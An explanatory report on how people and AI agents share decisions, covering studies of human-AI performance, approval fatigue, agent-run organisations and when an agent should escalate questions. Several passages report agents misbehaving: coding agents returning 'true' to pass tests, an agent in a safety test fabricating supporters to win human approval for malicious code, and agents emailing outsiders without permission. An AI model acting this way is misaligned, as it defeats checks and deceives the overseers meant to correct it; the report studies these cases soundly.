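Deciding what the limits should be takes a person's judgement. In the simulated emergency room, Menon and colleagues instructed the agent to put insured patients first, while messages urged it to put the sickest first. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, but an agent that moved a dying, uninsured patient to the front of the queue was counted as drifting. The researchers chose the insured-first rule to test obedience. A real hospital would need someone to decide whether the rule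 was acceptable and to answer for the result.

That person also has to be available when a case comes up. Voroshilov's agent could ask the manager whom to include, but the manager was a script with five stock replies, such as "Use your judgement, you've got the data in front of you." So the study could not show how many of the breaches a clear answer would have prevented.

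## How much human involvement helps: experiments, usage records and surveys

Voroshilov's agent could ask only a scripted manager, but other researchers have tested real people working with AI. To find out what people add, researchers need to score people alone, the AI alone, and both together. Suppose a clerk decides 70% of refund cases correctly, an agent 85%, and the clerk with the agent's advice 80%. The advice helps the clerk, but the shop would get more cases right by letting the agent decide. A researcher who never tested the agent alone would report the ten-point gain over the clerk but miss the five-point loss compared with the agent.

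### Together, or the better of the two alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever was better alone. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, those differences would be about 6.4 and 2.3 points.

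People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one of the pooled studies, which used the same design for several tasks, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. The AI also scored 73% on pictures of birds, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

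Combinations of people and AI performed worse when people had to choose from fixed options (−0.27). They performed slightly better when people had to create something, such as a text or an image (0.19), although that gain could be due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. The losses are therefore evidence about people who make the final decision, and only weak evidence about people who set the goal and leave the rest to the AI.

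Most of those experiments used older AI that sorted or predicted things. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built a version of the analysis that covers only generative AI and updates itself, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the figures. By 26 October it covered 420 papers and showed much the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of people alone or AI alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the team checked only small samples of their work.

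The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference could be chance. There is still reason to expect losses in more tasks as AI improves, because AI will outperform people in more of them. In the earlier experiments, adding a person as final judge reduced performance most in tasks where the AI was stronger.

Both comparisons set a high bar for people and AI working together, because the researchers identify the better performer after seeing the scores. A manager has to pick in advance and may pick wrongly. The researchers also chose each experiment's measure of success beforehand, so the losses do not show that people are bad at choosing goals. In the 2026 analysis, dividing a job into parts for people and parts for the AI was associated with better results. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the division may not have caused the better results, and the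 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that divided the job in advance.

### Agents working alone as the baseline

Human involvement did help in a stock-ordering game that Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran with 69 participants in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*. In each period, the player orders more of a product before knowing how much customers will want. The profit is the margin on each unit sold, minus a storage cost for each unit left over. Some deliveries arrive late or not at all. A conventional formula suggests an order size, which an agent or a person can follow or override.

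| Who decides the order | Average score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| The formula alone | 0.376 |
| An agent that sees the formula's suggestion, with a person giving guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| A person who sees the formula's suggestion | 0.466 |
| An agent that sees the formula's suggestion | 0.482 |
| A person who sees the agent's suggestion and its reasons | 0.534 |

People who made the final decision with the agent's advice scored about 11% more than the agent alone. Baek and colleagues estimate that at least 30% to 60% of participants, depending on the product, did better with the agent than they or the agent would have done alone. People helped most when the agent failed to notice a missing delivery.

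That help was with facts. The game had already fixed the trade-off between running out and overstocking, so participants did not have to decide how much a disappointed customer mattered. For example, if each sale earns $4 and each leftover unit costs $1 to store, the textbook rule for a single period is to stock enough to meet demand 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of the time. A better agent might notice the missing deliveries itself. The researchers' wider benchmark used Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini, which are not the strongest language models available.

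The result is similar for office work. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) tested tasks that depend on many related files. At every level of difficulty, 20 experts who could use agents as assistants clearly outperformed agents working alone. The experts had only the task instructions and the files, so their lead cannot come from private knowledge of what an employer wanted. Their skill at the work more likely explains it, and that advantage will shrink as agents acquire the same skill.

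*HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that varies how much human participation an agent gets, suggests that an agent also needs some ability to use human help. Participation improved results for most of the capable agents, but not for all agents. With human participation, GPT-4.1 completed 28.1% of the tasks it had failed alone, and DeepSeek-V3 completed 17.0%. Some of these successes may be luck, because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt without help. The recovery was most visible in coding and research, where tasks often depend on hidden information or repeated feedback.

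*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) compared agents with human colleagues in a much larger experiment. Ju and Aral gave 2,234 people 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report, and randomly paired each person with another participant or with an agent running on GPT-4o. People paired with agents produced 50% more ads per worker. Independent raters preferred the text of the agent-assisted ads but the images made by pairs of people. The agent-assisted ads also resembled one another more. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on X, where users saw them almost five million times. Overall, ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well.

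The agent could do everything a person could except submit an ad, so a person always decided when an ad was good enough. Ju and Aral did not test an agent working alone, so the experiment cannot show whether that decision improved anything. They found that people who spent their messages on instructions and planning produced more and better ads with an agent, while people who chatted produced fewer and worse ones. They did not assign these styles at random, so better workers may have given more instructions. The experiment also dates from October 2024 and used GPT-4o, which is now several generations old.

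### Rules and checks in place of a person

An owner who wants to spend less time on an agent might write down rules and checks instead. Johnson and Naimi (2026) tested this in *When Agent Governance Helps* on 75 simulated health administration tasks, such as asking an insurer to approve a treatment. They put a general procedure of about 5,200 characters before each task, covering how to plan and verify work and which kinds of decision an agent must not make alone.

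With the procedure, Claude Opus 4.8 got 40% of the approval requests entirely right, up from 24%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi 2.7-code each rose from 12% to 32%. But GPT-5.6 Sol did not improve, and Gemini got much worse at the insurer's job of deciding whether to grant such requests. Long instructions gave weaker models no reliable benefit. One of these models did better with a single sentence telling it to re-read everything it had saved than with the whole procedure. That sentence raised its passes from two in 20 to four, a difference small enough to be chance.

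A more specific text helped more. Johnson and Naimi wrote a program that gave the agent a definition of a finished job for each case, based on the policy that applied and on published US standards. The program had no access to the answer key. Opus 4.8 then got 68% of approval requests right on a single attempt, and 39% of the insurer's decisions, up from 8% with no help. In a third kind of task, managing patients' care, the agent did no better with this approach than with no procedure. The samples were only 25 tasks of each kind, and the researchers refined the method on the same benchmark, which may have inflated the scores.

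In these results, general rules constrained the agent, while rules that defined success for the specific case helped it most. Those definitions ultimately came from people, since regulators and insurers had written the standards and the program only selected the relevant ones.

Instructions did not fix every fault. In some cases, a software tool recommended submitting a request although the patient's record contained a fact that ruled it out. One leading model overruled the tool every time, while another followed it every time, even when the instructions explicitly allowed it to disagree. A person reviewing the request might have caught the error, but Johnson and Naimi left human approval steps out of the test, so their results cannot show how much such steps help.

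### How people supervise agents in practice

In experiments, researchers set how much people take part, whereas usage records show how much users choose to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions, including sessions with Claude Code. The median stretch of work between one human message and the next lasted 45 seconds, but the longest stretches grew quickly. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

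Experienced users approve individual actions less often than new users do, and interrupt more. New users let Claude act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The share of turns in which users interrupt rises from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as people no longer checking each step and instead intervening when something goes wrong. Another possibility is that people who like to leave agents alone are more likely to keep using the product.

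Claude also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user pick an approach | 35% | To supply technical details that Claude lacked, or correct it | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude took too long, got stuck or did too much | 17% |
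| To find out what an unclear request meant | 13% | They could manage without further help | 7% |
| To ask for a password or access | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

People changed what they wanted in only one interruption in 20. In most of the others, they supplied facts or dealt with a practical problem, as people did for the agents that ran shops. Claude's own stops were closer to questions about goals, because the right response to a vague request or the choice between approaches may depend on what the user values. Many such choices are purely technical, though, so the 35% overstates how often the agent needed a value judgement.

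Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better models would explain both changes, so the figures do not show that intervening less improved the work. *Atria Dawn* (2026), an AI developer's account of using agents to build its own model, tracked how many actions agents took per human prompt among 22 participants. It similarly cautions that a rise in this ratio does not show how valuable the delegated work is.

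### When reviewers approve almost everything

People who have to approve hundreds of actions stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness.

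Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through each tester's coding session, the vendor replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier, which automatically blocks risky commands, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

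Having a person review every command after the automatic check would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because testers stopped just six commands that the classifier had let through. The testers had less at stake than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic wants customers to use the automatic check, so the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary work. The fall in vigilance over a session is more informative, because it comes from comparing testers in the same setting.

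Reviewers of finished code show a milder version of the pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked changes that coding agents had proposed to public software projects. People approved 27.9% of the changes in the tenth of reviews where the reviewer had the least experience with agents, and 42.4% in the tenth where the reviewer had the most. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Splitting each reviewer's record into an earlier and a later half gives a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%.

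Better code could explain part of the rise, since the coding agents received updates during the seven months and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Even the experienced reviewers approved fewer than half of the agents' changes and rejected or only commented on the rest. Reviewing a finished piece of work seems to hold people's attention better than approving one command after another.

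Some requests are also impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not reveal what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. Because the study covers only mishaps, it cannot show how often automatic approval goes well.

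### What people say, and what they produce

Surveys give more positive results about working with AI than the experiments do. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June. Of those who use AI in their jobs, 80% said it had made them more productive, and about half said it helped them make better decisions. But only 37% of respondents said AI had contributed at all to their organisation's operating earnings, about the same as a year earlier, even though more large companies were using agents widely.

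Both figures are self-reports, and both can be right. If an employee drafts refund decisions in half the time but waits just as long for a manager to approve them, the employee feels more productive while the team handles no more cases. Saved time affects the firm's accounts only when the firm sells more, spends less or puts the time to other profitable use.

Executives and senior managers made up 72% of the people who answered the questions about their own experience of AI. Among them, 31% reported at least one strain, such as mental fatigue or too much AI output to deal with, compared with 47% of middle managers and other employees. This may be because senior people set directions for AI-assisted work while others supply the missing details and check the results, but the survey did not test this.

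Evidence on how long checking takes is weaker. A newsletter writer, mvidmar (2026), relays an estimate that AI saves users 11 hours a week but that they spend 6.4 hours checking its work, for a net saving of 4.6 hours. Anthropic's usage records show how often people supply context or corrections, but not how long this takes.

Research may be shifting in the same direction. In a September 2026 survey by Codreanu and colleagues, 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. A longer list of ideas is useful if someone can pick out the good ones, but each idea still needs a test.

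In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 75% of the business leaders surveyed agreed that people working with agents create more value than automation alone. That is an opinion, and the pooled experiments show that it is often wrong when the AI performs better than the people.

Measurements of output are more mixed than the survey results. Ju and Aral's participants made 50% more ads. According to Anthropic, business customers who use Claude Code's automatic check submit about 25% more code changes, but they chose to use it, so the check may not have caused the increase, and nobody reported the value of the extra changes. Johnson and Naimi cite a controlled study from 2025 in which experienced developers took about 19% longer on familiar software when they used AI, though coding agents have improved a great deal since then.

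### At the start, in the middle or at the end

People already concentrate their effort at the start. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) classifies the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

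Users who knew their subject better tended to get better results. Of the sessions in which Claude rated the user a novice at the task, 15% ended with hard evidence of success, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Users did not need programming skill to be rated experts. Anthropic's example is an accountant who has never used Python but can specify exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce.

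Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, value and month, so its result is less likely to come from experts choosing easier work. But Claude inferred users' expertise partly from whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went well could make its user look more expert. Johnson and Naimi's experiment is small, but it compares the same tasks with and without a clear definition of success. Together, the two studies give fairly good evidence that human involvement at the start helps.

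Users also scrutinise plans much more closely than single actions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests for permission. These rejections show that people make choices when they review plans, but do not prove that the revised plans were better.

There is less evidence that steering an agent partway through a task helps. In the stock-ordering game, the agent scored 0.464 with guidance every four periods and 0.482 with none, a gap small enough to be chance. Shen and colleagues' untrained supervisors did harm when they stepped in at every handover, but they were AI agents, not people. The AI Village's fundraisers do not show whether advice helped, because the viewers who gave advice also gave money. Usage records show that people often step in to supply missing context. An agent may well fail without that context, but no experiment here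 measured how much supplying it helps.

Both the best and the worst results came from human review at the end. People who judged one order at a time, with the agent's reasons in front of them, got the highest score in the game, while people who clicked through dozens of commands missed almost every dangerous one. The two cases differed in the number of decisions, and also in that the players had information to add. A missing delivery became visible only after the game had begun, so no instruction written at the start could have mentioned it.

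The same applies to an owner whose agent handles refunds. The owner knows from the start how much a loyal customer is worth, so it makes sense to tell the agent then. If a courier loses a van full of kettles midweek, the owner can only pass that on once the news arrives. Approving each routine refund adds little unless the owner can see something in the case that the agent cannot.

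## Ways to divide decisions between people and agents

An owner can tell an agent at the start what a loyal customer is worth and pass on news when it arrives, but someone still has to make the decisions that come up in between. Companies and researchers have designed many ways to divide those decisions. The designs differ in who sets the goal, who makes the trade-offs and who applies the values that rule out some methods.

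### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the role their design leaves to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, adopts these five roles and traces the idea to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work that predates AI agents.

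Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice that developers make, separate from how capable the model is. To show this, they describe one agent at all five levels of autonomy, with the same model, tools and request. In the example, the user asks how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out.

| User's role | What the user does | What the agent settles alone |
|---|---|---|
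| Operator | Plans the work and asks for help with searches, summaries and code | How to carry out each small request |
| Collaborator | Edits the agent's plan, keeps some tasks and can take over the rest | How to do the tasks the user hands over |
| Consultant | Comments on the plan and findings, and answers questions | Most of the steps |
| Approver | Supplies passwords and confirms important choices | The plan, the sources and a proposed format for the report |
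| Observer | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off | Everything after the request |

The user makes the request at every level, so even an observer has set the goal. The scale therefore measures oversight more than direction, though the agent makes more of the trade-offs as the user's role moves towards observer. A consultant can tell the agent what the report should achieve. An approver accepts or rejects a choice the agent has already made, such as writing a casual document in bullet points. If the approver rejects it, the agent chooses which other formats to offer.

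In this scheme the user can be another agent. If a chatbot consults a specialist medical agent, the chatbot is the medical agent's user. A company could truthfully report that every agent has an approver, even if many of the approvers are agents. To find out who decides, someone has to follow the chain of approvers up to a person.

Feng and colleagues suggest testing an agent by first letting it work alone. If it misses a set score, the user adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches the score. The least help it needs determines its level of autonomy, which an outside body could certify as a maximum. The benchmark HAS-Bench showed that agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt without help, so each round would need to be compared with a plain retry. The test also needs tasks with a known standard of success. It could show that an agent finds the right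 economic data without help, but not that it would treat customers as the business owner wants.

They doubt the observer level is worth building in most cases, because small errors can compound with nobody to correct them. They make exceptions for closed test environments and for work so complex that a person would add errors.

Businesses tend to describe something close to the approver role. Fortune (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that finds suppliers within set targets for cost, quality, risk and compliance, and refers exceptions to a person. Hala Jalwan, whose start-up Rivio.ai builds such agents, says someone still has to set the objective, define the boundaries and decide when the agent should escalate.

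Targets like these rule out some suppliers but do not rank the rest. Suppose the limits are $100,000 and 5% late deliveries. One supplier charges $95,000 and is late 4% of the time, and another charges $98,000 and is late 1% of the time. Both meet the limits, so neither is an exception and the agent chooses between them without asking. Unless someone has told it how much punctuality is worth, it decides for itself how to weigh punctuality against price.

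### Software that nobody reads

StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to companies' systems, has gone further. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, by its chief technology officer, McCarthy (2026), describes a "software factory" that three people founded in July 2025 on the rules that people must not write or review code. StrongDM says that people define what a system should do, the situations it must handle and the constraints that matter. Agents then write, test and revise the software until it works.

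The agents soon found shortcuts. Some wrote code that always returned "true", which passes any test that expects that answer. In a login check, a function like that would let everybody in.

The team responded by writing scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often stored them where the coding agents could not see them. Willison, who saw a demonstration, compares this to hiring an outside testing team. A language model judges the runs, and the software's "satisfaction" score is the estimated share that would satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the agents also built working copies of services such as Slack and Google Drive.

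People still set the goal in this design, but the score doesn't show some of the trade-offs. Suppose two versions of a login system each satisfy users in 990 runs out of 1,000. One version locks out an employee in each of its ten failures, while the other lets in an intruder. Both score 99%, but a security firm's customers would much prefer the first. Somebody has to weight the failures or write a separate rule for the serious ones, and somebody has to decide whether 99% is enough.

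Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the model judging the software may share the blind spots of the models that wrote it. The chief executive in Anthropic's shop had this problem. StrongDM's judge has better material because people helped to shape its scenarios, but a model still interprets them. Stanford Law School also points out that no industry standard defines a sufficient score, and that contracts still carry the disclaimers companies wrote for software that people had checked.

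It is also unclear whether the three engineers, the company or the supplier of the model should answer for a fault in code that no person has seen. People did choose the scenarios and the passing score, so a customer could hold the company responsible for those choices. Finding the cause of a fault may be harder, because people who stop reading code can lose the skill.

McCarthy explains how the factory works but does not report how often its software fails. He does say that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens has "room for improvement", but token spending is a poor measure of useful work, since agents can use up tokens without producing anything customers want.

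### Agents that decide when to ask

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, accepts that such factories can suit software, which has fairly clear tests of whether it works. In his newsletter One Useful Thing, he argues that most organisations should not try to minimise human involvement, because much of the value of work comes from people having a say or discovering something unexpected. He and Lilach Mollick, his wife and research partner, propose a "Twilight Factory", in which agents do most of the work and a facilitator agent decides when to involve people.

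The most obvious reason for an agent to consult a person is to get approval. The Mollicks think an agent should not spend money, contact outsiders or open sensitive material without asking. Ethan Mollick once asked two agents to help with a task, and one of them emailed a colleague. He blames himself, because he had earlier given the agent permission to send email, though not for this purpose.

Feng and colleagues' consultant-level agent also asks for facts, expert knowledge or preferences that only the user has. The Mollicks' own argument implies that an agent should also report surprising results, even when it needs no decision from the user, if much of the value of work lies in discovery. For example, it might report that a badly packed kettle causes half of a shop's refunds.

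A facilitator also has to know whom to ask. One Useful Thing's *The Organizational AI Gap* says agents usually return to whoever started the task, when someone else may have the authority or the knowledge. In a trial at Google, researchers placed an AI teammate on more than 20 teams for five months. It got a lot done but often contacted senior people about minor problems. When someone asked about progress on a poster, it posted a link to a draft that the owner did not want others to see yet. A new benchmark found that AI teammates often gave way to a person who pushed hard for their own interests at the team's expense. People therefore need to tell a facilitator who may decide what, or the most insistent colleague will end up setting the priorities.

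Asking does not help if the agent manipulates the person it asks. One Useful Thing describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. When it found that a person had to approve the change, it invented other people to argue in its favour. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and no harm resulted. A rule requiring approval therefore protects people only if the agent describes its request honestly or someone can check the description.

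Ethan Mollick has since come to think that detailed human planning matters less, according to Adevărul's *Agenții de inteligență artificială nu mai așteaptă instrucțiuni*, a Romanian report. When he sketched three teams to help choose a topic for his newsletter, the coding agent Codex organised 13 agents to do the work. Other agents have started work he had not asked for. One found a mistake in a letter to his local government and prepared a correction. Another noticed that a flight voucher was about to expire, and contacted the airline once he told it to. The Twilight Factory aims for roughly the division seen in the voucher case, where the agent spotted the problem and he decided what to do about it.

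### A division staffed by agents

On 1 August 2026, the Japanese technology company NEC set up a division whose head, board, managers and employees are all AI agents. The division analyses the company's performance, runs simulations and looks for early signs of risk. People keep final oversight, evaluation and decisions, according to MLex's *Japan's NEC launches autonomous AI corporate unit* (2026).

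大河原, in *NECがつくった「AIだけの部署」、本当の狙い*, reports that when another part of NEC needs something, an AI manager creates the agents for the job and gives each one a role. Every agent starts with NEC's code of values, statement of purpose and internal rules. Ang (2026), in *NEC created a division run by AI agents*, reports that the division grew from 17 AI employees to 36 in about six weeks, and that by December an NEC executive put the number at "70 or 80".

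In NEC's AI-only division, a weekly survey collects problems and suggestions from all the agents, and the AI board debates them. The agents fix what they can within the division. They ask people for missing data, permissions or background knowledge, as ITmedia's *NECが新設した「AIオンリー組織」、仕事はどう回る？* explains. 오 reports in *AI직원 35명 고용 '무인 부서'...한달 '인건비' 단돈 300만원* that agents have demoted an agent whose role did not suit it, after a personnel interview.

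The agents therefore have wide authority over how the division runs, but other departments supply the work and executives decide what to do with the results. It is less clear who decides trade-offs. 大河原 reports that staff can look up each agent's working values, such as putting careful checking ahead of speed, but not whether staff or agents chose them. The choice between care and speed matters in a division that looks for risks, because a rough warning before the executives meet may be more useful than a careful one afterwards.

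In a July trial at NEC, the time needed to prepare analysis for executive meetings fell to about a seventh. The agents' tokens cost about ¥350,000 that month, excluding the cost of building, maintaining and securing the system. The trial's figures don't measure whether the executives made better decisions. NEC, which plans to sell what it has learned to customers, says the agents' forecasts improved discussions with its business units, which had tended to report cautious numbers.

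Some of the agents' survey answers complain that people take too long to decide. These complaints are weak evidence of a bottleneck, because agents asked for problems every week will report some, much as Moltbook's checklist produced posts. However, NEC's managers have the same worry. Kenichi Wakabayashi of NEC says in *人間はゴールを決めることに集中 NECが進めるAIエージェント時代の組織改革*, a sponsored article in 日経ビジネス電子版 Special, that work stops between steps whenever the person responsible is in a meeting or on holiday. NEC's sales agents now take their goal from the calendar and begin researching a customer as soon as a salesperson enters a meeting, without anyone instructing them.

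### Rules for whole populations

People cannot follow the work of larger groups of agents. OpenAI's agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages while solving the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Adevărul. Reading one message a second without a break would take 31 days, but the agents finished in 88 hours. Some researchers therefore want people to design the rules agents work under and leave individual decisions to the agents.

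Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes that people keep authority over collective priorities and acceptable risks while agents choose the methods. Research grant committees today usually judge the importance of the problem, the quality of the approach and the ability of the researchers together. Törnberg thinks this reflects a shortage of researchers. If agents were plentiful, people could decide which problems matter, set aside money for them, and reward independently confirmed progress, whatever the method.

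Such rewards could make agents concentrate on whatever the rules measure and neglect unexpected discoveries. Törnberg acknowledges this, and wants room for open-ended exploration and a way to revise the goals. The people who set priorities should also answer to those affected by them, since leaving decisions to people could otherwise mean that one company decides for everybody.

Törnberg suggests running matched groups of agents under different rules and comparing the results. These experiments could show whether agents follow the goals they are given, but not whether those goals are legitimate. Törnberg also runs MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI agents, which applies five of the proposal's seven principles, covering matters such as reviewing, editorial authority and error correction. The journal doesn't test human direction, the principle most relevant here, because it is not one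 of the five.

Asaria and colleagues advise giving agents a purpose instead of a goal, as part of a larger system they are already running. A few hundred agents act as lead researchers and direct groups that bring the total to about ten thousand agents. A human "mayor" announces a call for proposals with a budget, and each lead researcher that receives the call either applies or declines and explains why. Three AI judges score every proposal on whether the method supports the claim, whether the work is worth its cost, and whether it is worth the risk. The best proposals receive computing time.

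The funding rule is itself a goal that somebody chose. This does not undermine Törnberg's design, which openly gives that choice to people, but it is a stronger objection to a system meant to do without assigned goals. The mayor writes the calls, picks the laboratories that receive them, sets the budget and can change the judges' instructions. If the scores are simply added up, a proposal with 80 for method, 80 for value and 50 for boldness beats one with 65, 65 and 75, by 210 to 205. If the mayor counts boldness twice, the second proposal wins by 280 to 260. The mayor can therefore change what the society studies by changing one number, without telling any agent what to study.

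A funding rule still leaves more undecided than an ordinary goal does. The mayor's first instruction was to improve the pretraining of language models, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text, but it didn't specify a technique. The laboratories chose to study "growth", which means building a large model from a smaller trained one instead of starting from nothing. One laboratory then asked whether the computing used to train the small model should count toward the total. Another rebuilt the experiment with that computing included, and reported reaching the same quality with about 30% less computing overall. Other laboratories tested the claim and did not all agree.

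The mayor based later calls on the laboratories' papers, so the agents influenced their own goals without controlling them. One open call named no direction, and the laboratories proposed topics unrelated to growth. Those proposals still had to satisfy judges whose questions people had written. Human choices therefore remain, as the objection says, but the agents also make important choices.

Asaria and colleagues point out that agents could in principle take over the calls, the invitations and the judges' instructions, because all of these are text. The size of the budget is the only thing agents could not take over, so the researchers see it as the natural point of human control. A mayor with only this power could stop the society or shrink it, but could hardly steer it. People would keep a strong form of oversight but give up most of the direction.

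It is not yet known whether the system works better than the alternatives, because Asaria and colleagues have not compared it with a supervisor agent that assigns tasks, or with unorganised agents, using the same computing resources. Outside experts have not reviewed the system's papers. Proposals are also so easy to produce that their number has become a problem. One small call drew close to a hundred, and the researchers are considering charging for applications or limiting how many each laboratory can submit.

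| Design | Who sets the goal | Who makes the trade-offs | Who applies the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues' approver | The user | The agent, with the user confirming important choices | The user, for actions listed in advance |
| Software factory | People, in specifications and scenarios | People where the scenarios cover the case, otherwise agents | Agents, under constraints that people write |
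| Twilight Factory | People | Agents, until the facilitator involves someone | People, through approval |
| NEC's division | Other departments and executives | Agents inside the division, executives outside it | Agents, using NEC's code, with people controlling governance |
| Törnberg's institutions | People who answer to those affected | People for acceptable risks, agents for methods | People |
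| Asaria and colleagues' society | The mayor, influenced by agents' papers | AI judges | Largely the judges' instructions, with the mayor able to cut funds |

### When a question is worth the interruption

All the designs that let agents ask for help need a way to decide when a question is worth a person's time. As a starting point, suppose an agent has chosen an action and believes, with probability *p*, that the choice is right. If a mistake would cause a loss of *L*, the expected loss from acting at once is (1 − *p*)*L*.

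If it asks first, the question costs *c*, which covers the person's time and the delay. The person corrects a wrong choice with probability *d*, so some risk remains, and the expected cost is *c* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*)*L*. Asking is better when this is smaller than (1 − *p*)*L*, which simplifies to:

*d*(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

Suppose a refund agent is 90% sure of a decision, a mistake would cost $200, and asking a manager costs $10. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is $20. Asking is worthwhile if the manager catches every mistake, because that avoids the full $20, but not if the manager catches only 40% of mistakes, because that avoids only $8. The agent should ask the first manager whenever it is less than 95% sure, and the second only when it is less than 87.5% sure.

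An agent should therefore ask better reviewers more questions. But *d* changes, because people who approve hundreds of requests stop reading them closely. An agent that asks too often makes all its questions less useful, including the important ones.

The formula also assumes that the person never overturns a correct decision. Suppose the manager catches 80% of mistakes but also overturns 5% of correct decisions, at a cost of $200 each. On average, asking the manager saves $16 in caught mistakes and loses 0.05 × 0.9 × $200 = $9 in overturned correct decisions. The net benefit is $7, less than the $10 it costs to ask.

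One answer can also settle many cases. If 50 customers are each three days past the deadline, asking the less attentive manager about each one costs $10 and saves $8 per customer. One question about how to treat late claims still costs $10, but saves $400 if the answer applies to all 50. An agent should therefore ask for a policy where it can, rather than a decision on each case.

Setting an agent's policy beforehand can take people less time than reviewing everything it produces. chiefmartec's *Not all humans in the loop are equal* contrasts a marketer who reviews every message an agent writes with one who spends an hour defining which claims and offers are allowed and which situations need a person. Reviewing 400 messages at two minutes each would take more than 13 hours.

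A person can use a similar calculation to decide whether to give an agent a task at all. One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* compares the time a task takes by hand with the time it takes to request, wait for and check the agent's work, possibly more than once. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and each attempt with the agent takes 20 minutes. If half the attempts succeed, using the agent takes 40 minutes on average, which is faster. If only a quarter succeed, it takes 80 minutes on average, and the person should do the work. This assumes that the person can recognise a good result.

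The escalation rule fails if the agent is overconfident. For example, an agent might report 99% confidence in decisions that are right only 80% of the time. If its manager is always right, the agent calculates that asking would save $2, so it does not ask. Asking would actually save $40. The error is worst where the agent most overestimates its own ability, because it will not refer those cases to anyone.

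An owner can check a random sample of decisions instead of relying on the agent's own estimate. If the agent gave 200 decisions a confidence of 99%, and the owner agrees with 160 of them, the rule should use 80% for decisions of that kind. The owner may be able to check questions of fact against records, but can only check trade-offs against their own judgement. GitLab's *Working with agents* similarly advises widening an agent's freedom only as far as people can verify its work. It also warns that people tend to skip reviews under time pressure if the workflow does not require them.

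Whether an agent needs to ask a person first also depends on whether its mistakes can be undone. If a shop can reverse a payment the next day, the agent can make it without asking, because someone who checks a sample the next day can still correct a mistake. But when Andon Café's agent emailed officials under a colleague's name, nobody could undo it once the officials had read the message. Asking about an action like that is only useful before the agent takes it.

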